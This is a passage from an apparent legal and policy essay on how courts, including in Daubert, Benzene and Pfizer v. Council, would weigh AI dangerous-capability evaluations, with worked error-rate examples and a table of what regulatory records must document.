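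The Court was more lenient that year in *Baltimore Gas and Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council*. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that permanently buried waste would release no radiation into the environment. Nobody could be sure of that, but the commission had considered and disclosed the uncertainty, and was using the assumption for a limited purpose. The justices upheld the assumption and said judges should be especially deferential when an agency makes scientific predictions within its own field.

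That deference would protect an agency whether it blocked a model or cleared one. If officials stated and explained their assumption that a model that fails the imitation attack would also fail against a real hospital, a court might well accept it even if many researchers doubted it. Courts are therefore more likely to catch a decision the agency failed to explain than one it explained but got wrong.

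### Expert witnesses

Courts would ask different questions if a judge had to decide the case on expert testimony, as under Anthropic's draft bill. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court required federal trial judges to check that an expert's method is reliable before admitting the testimony. A judge can consider whether others can test the method, whether it has been peer reviewed, how often it goes wrong, what standards control its use and whether specialists generally accept it. These rules govern trial evidence and wouldn't ordinarily apply when a court reviews an agency's own record.

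Evidence of a successful attack on a test network should hold up fairly well under *Daubert*. The expert could show the logs, and the other side could repeat the attack if it had the same model and network. An expert who testified that a model lacks an ability would have more trouble, because nobody knows how often evaluators miss one. An expert who used the test result to estimate more than $1 billion in damage would also have more trouble. The judge might admit the logs and exclude the forecast, which would leave the government with proof of what the model can do but not of the harm that the draft bill requires it to show. People who sued a developer after an attack would face the same rules, but they could point to actual harm.

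### Precaution in European law

European courts more openly allow regulators to act on uncertain evidence, under the precautionary principle. In 1998 the Council of the European Union banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster, because it feared that resistant bacteria would pass from animals to people. Pfizer, which made the drug, pointed out that the EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition had not found an immediate risk.

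The EU's Court of First Instance upheld the ban in *Pfizer Animal Health v. Council* (2002). It held that the institutions could act before the risk was fully proven, but not on conjecture. They needed a scientific assessment as thorough as the circumstances allowed. They couldn't demand zero risk, because no product could meet that standard. They could reject their scientific advisers' opinion only by giving reasons of comparable scientific weight.

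OpenAI's August finding about Astra would probably have been enough under that approach, since it drew on test results and expert assessments. A rule restricting every model whose danger nobody could rule out would probably have failed, because it would amount to demanding zero risk. The American and European decisions start from different principles, but both reject that demand. They differ more on what an agency may do when it has some scientific support but can't say that a significant risk is more likely than not. In that situation, *Pfizer* gives a European regulator more room to act than Stevens gave OSHA.

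### When the standard blocks the evidence

A strict standard can also stop regulators from learning whether a danger exists. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) warns that lawmakers who wait for strong evidence before they regulate may never get it, because companies disclose selectively, some harms are hard to study in a laboratory, and there are no records of a kind of disaster that hasn't happened yet. The paper cites the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. At 95 percent confidence, nine successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28 percent.

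They also point out that lawyers advise companies not to write down the dangers they notice, because opponents could use the documents in court. If the government has the burden of proof and the developer has no duty to test, the developer's safest legal strategy may be to avoid looking for dangers. They add that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries delayed regulation for years by demanding more proof.

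"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" distinguishes substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they do it. It lists 15 process measures that would produce evidence, including model registration, outside risk assessments, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. It argues that a lack of evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule but is a reason to adopt process rules sooner.

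The argument against a low standard is that it invites arbitrary action. Officials who need little evidence can restrict a company they dislike, and the June 2026 license requirement for Anthropic's models showed how hard it is to contest an unpublished finding. Casper and colleagues quote an article by Bommasani and other researchers, who argue that policies that commit a government heavily should meet a high evidentiary standard. The two positions are closer than they sound, because Casper and colleagues don't defend banning a product on weak evidence.

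They disagree more about rules that fall in between. A license gate that requires testing is a process rule, since it doesn't depend on the result, but it can delay a product for weeks. Casper and colleagues call the downside of registration practically negligible, but that is harder to say of a 60-day wait. Their argument works better for duties that run alongside development, such as keeping records and giving evaluators early access.

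The worked example shows why it matters that a regulator can order more tests. At a prior of 50 percent, a clean result left an 18 percent chance that the model was dangerous. A second independent test would reduce that to 4.7 percent if it came back clean, which justifies release, or raise it to 64 percent if it didn't. If the law let officials require the second test only after they had proven the danger, they would have to either block a model that is probably safe or release it with an 18 percent chance that it is dangerous.

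Regulators outside AI have used a lower standard for gathering evidence than for acting on it. In the *Benzene* case, Stevens suggested that OSHA could require monitoring and medical tests for workers exposed below the legal limit, and use the results to check whether it had set the limit correctly. In a later dispute over cottonseed mills, OSHA found too little evidence of a significant risk that lower exposure limits could substantially reduce, according to a brief from the U.S. Department of Justice. The medical experts still unanimously recommended monitoring the workers' health, partly to find out how large the risk was.

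An AI law could follow the same pattern and limit the abuse of a low standard by restricting what regulators can do under it. If a finding of "cannot rule it out" allowed officials only to require further tests and stronger security, and they had to give written reasons, a hostile official could cause a developer some expense but couldn't take its product off the market.

### What a result has to document

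A regulator needs a good record from the start. The U.S. Supreme Court noted in the *Benzene* case that courts judge an agency's decision by the reasons the agency gave for it, so officials can't supply better reasons later. What the record must contain depends on how the law uses the evaluation result. Each use in the table below also requires everything in the rows above it.

| Legal use | What the record must show | What it can leave open |
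|---|---|---|
| Gate on testing | The exact model version, the date and which safeguards were on; who ran and paid for the test, and with what access; every run, including abandoned ones | How accurate the score is |
| Trigger | What counted as success, and how the evaluators treated cheating; the harness, token budget and number of attempts; why a likely attacker couldn't get much more out of the model | Whether the ability would lead to real harm |
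| Evidence weighed with other evidence | Roughly how often the test errs in each direction; which other evidence depends on the same test; findings that point the other way | The exact probability of danger |
| Gate on results | The prior and its source; both error rates, with ranges; the cost ratio and who chose it; the link between the task and the harm in the statute; when the result expires | Nothing above |

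The gate on testing needs the shortest record because the regulator only has to check whether the right test took place. The test's version and date still matter. By September 22, OpenAI had updated some of its alignment evaluations and added Astra's results on the new versions, according to the change log kept with Astra's system card, the document describing the model's safety tests (OpenAI, 2026). A court that compared a developer's claim with the wrong version of a test could find a contradiction where none existed.

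When an evaluation is used to trigger a duty, the most important entry in the record is the one about attackers. A genuine success can impose the duty without that entry, but if the model fails and the developer therefore avoids the duty, the record has to explain why someone with more time, money or access wouldn't have succeeded.

An official who weighs an evaluation result with other evidence needs to know which other sources miss the same things. The official should also record contrary evidence, because courts look for evidence an agency discarded, and the public can't otherwise tell whether the official considered it.

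A gate based on test results requires numbers that regulators don't yet have, but regulators could use ranges instead. Suppose a regulator can say only that a model has a 5 to 15 percent chance of being dangerous before testing, and that the test catches 60 to 90 percent of dangerous models and clears 90 percent of safe ones. A cleared model would then have between a 0.6 and a 7.3 percent chance of being dangerous. If the limit were 4.8 percent, the optimistic figures would justify release, but the pessimistic ones would justify a block. The record should state that the test didn't settle the question. The burden of proof would then decide the case. The developer would have to wait if it bore the burden, and could release the model if the government did.
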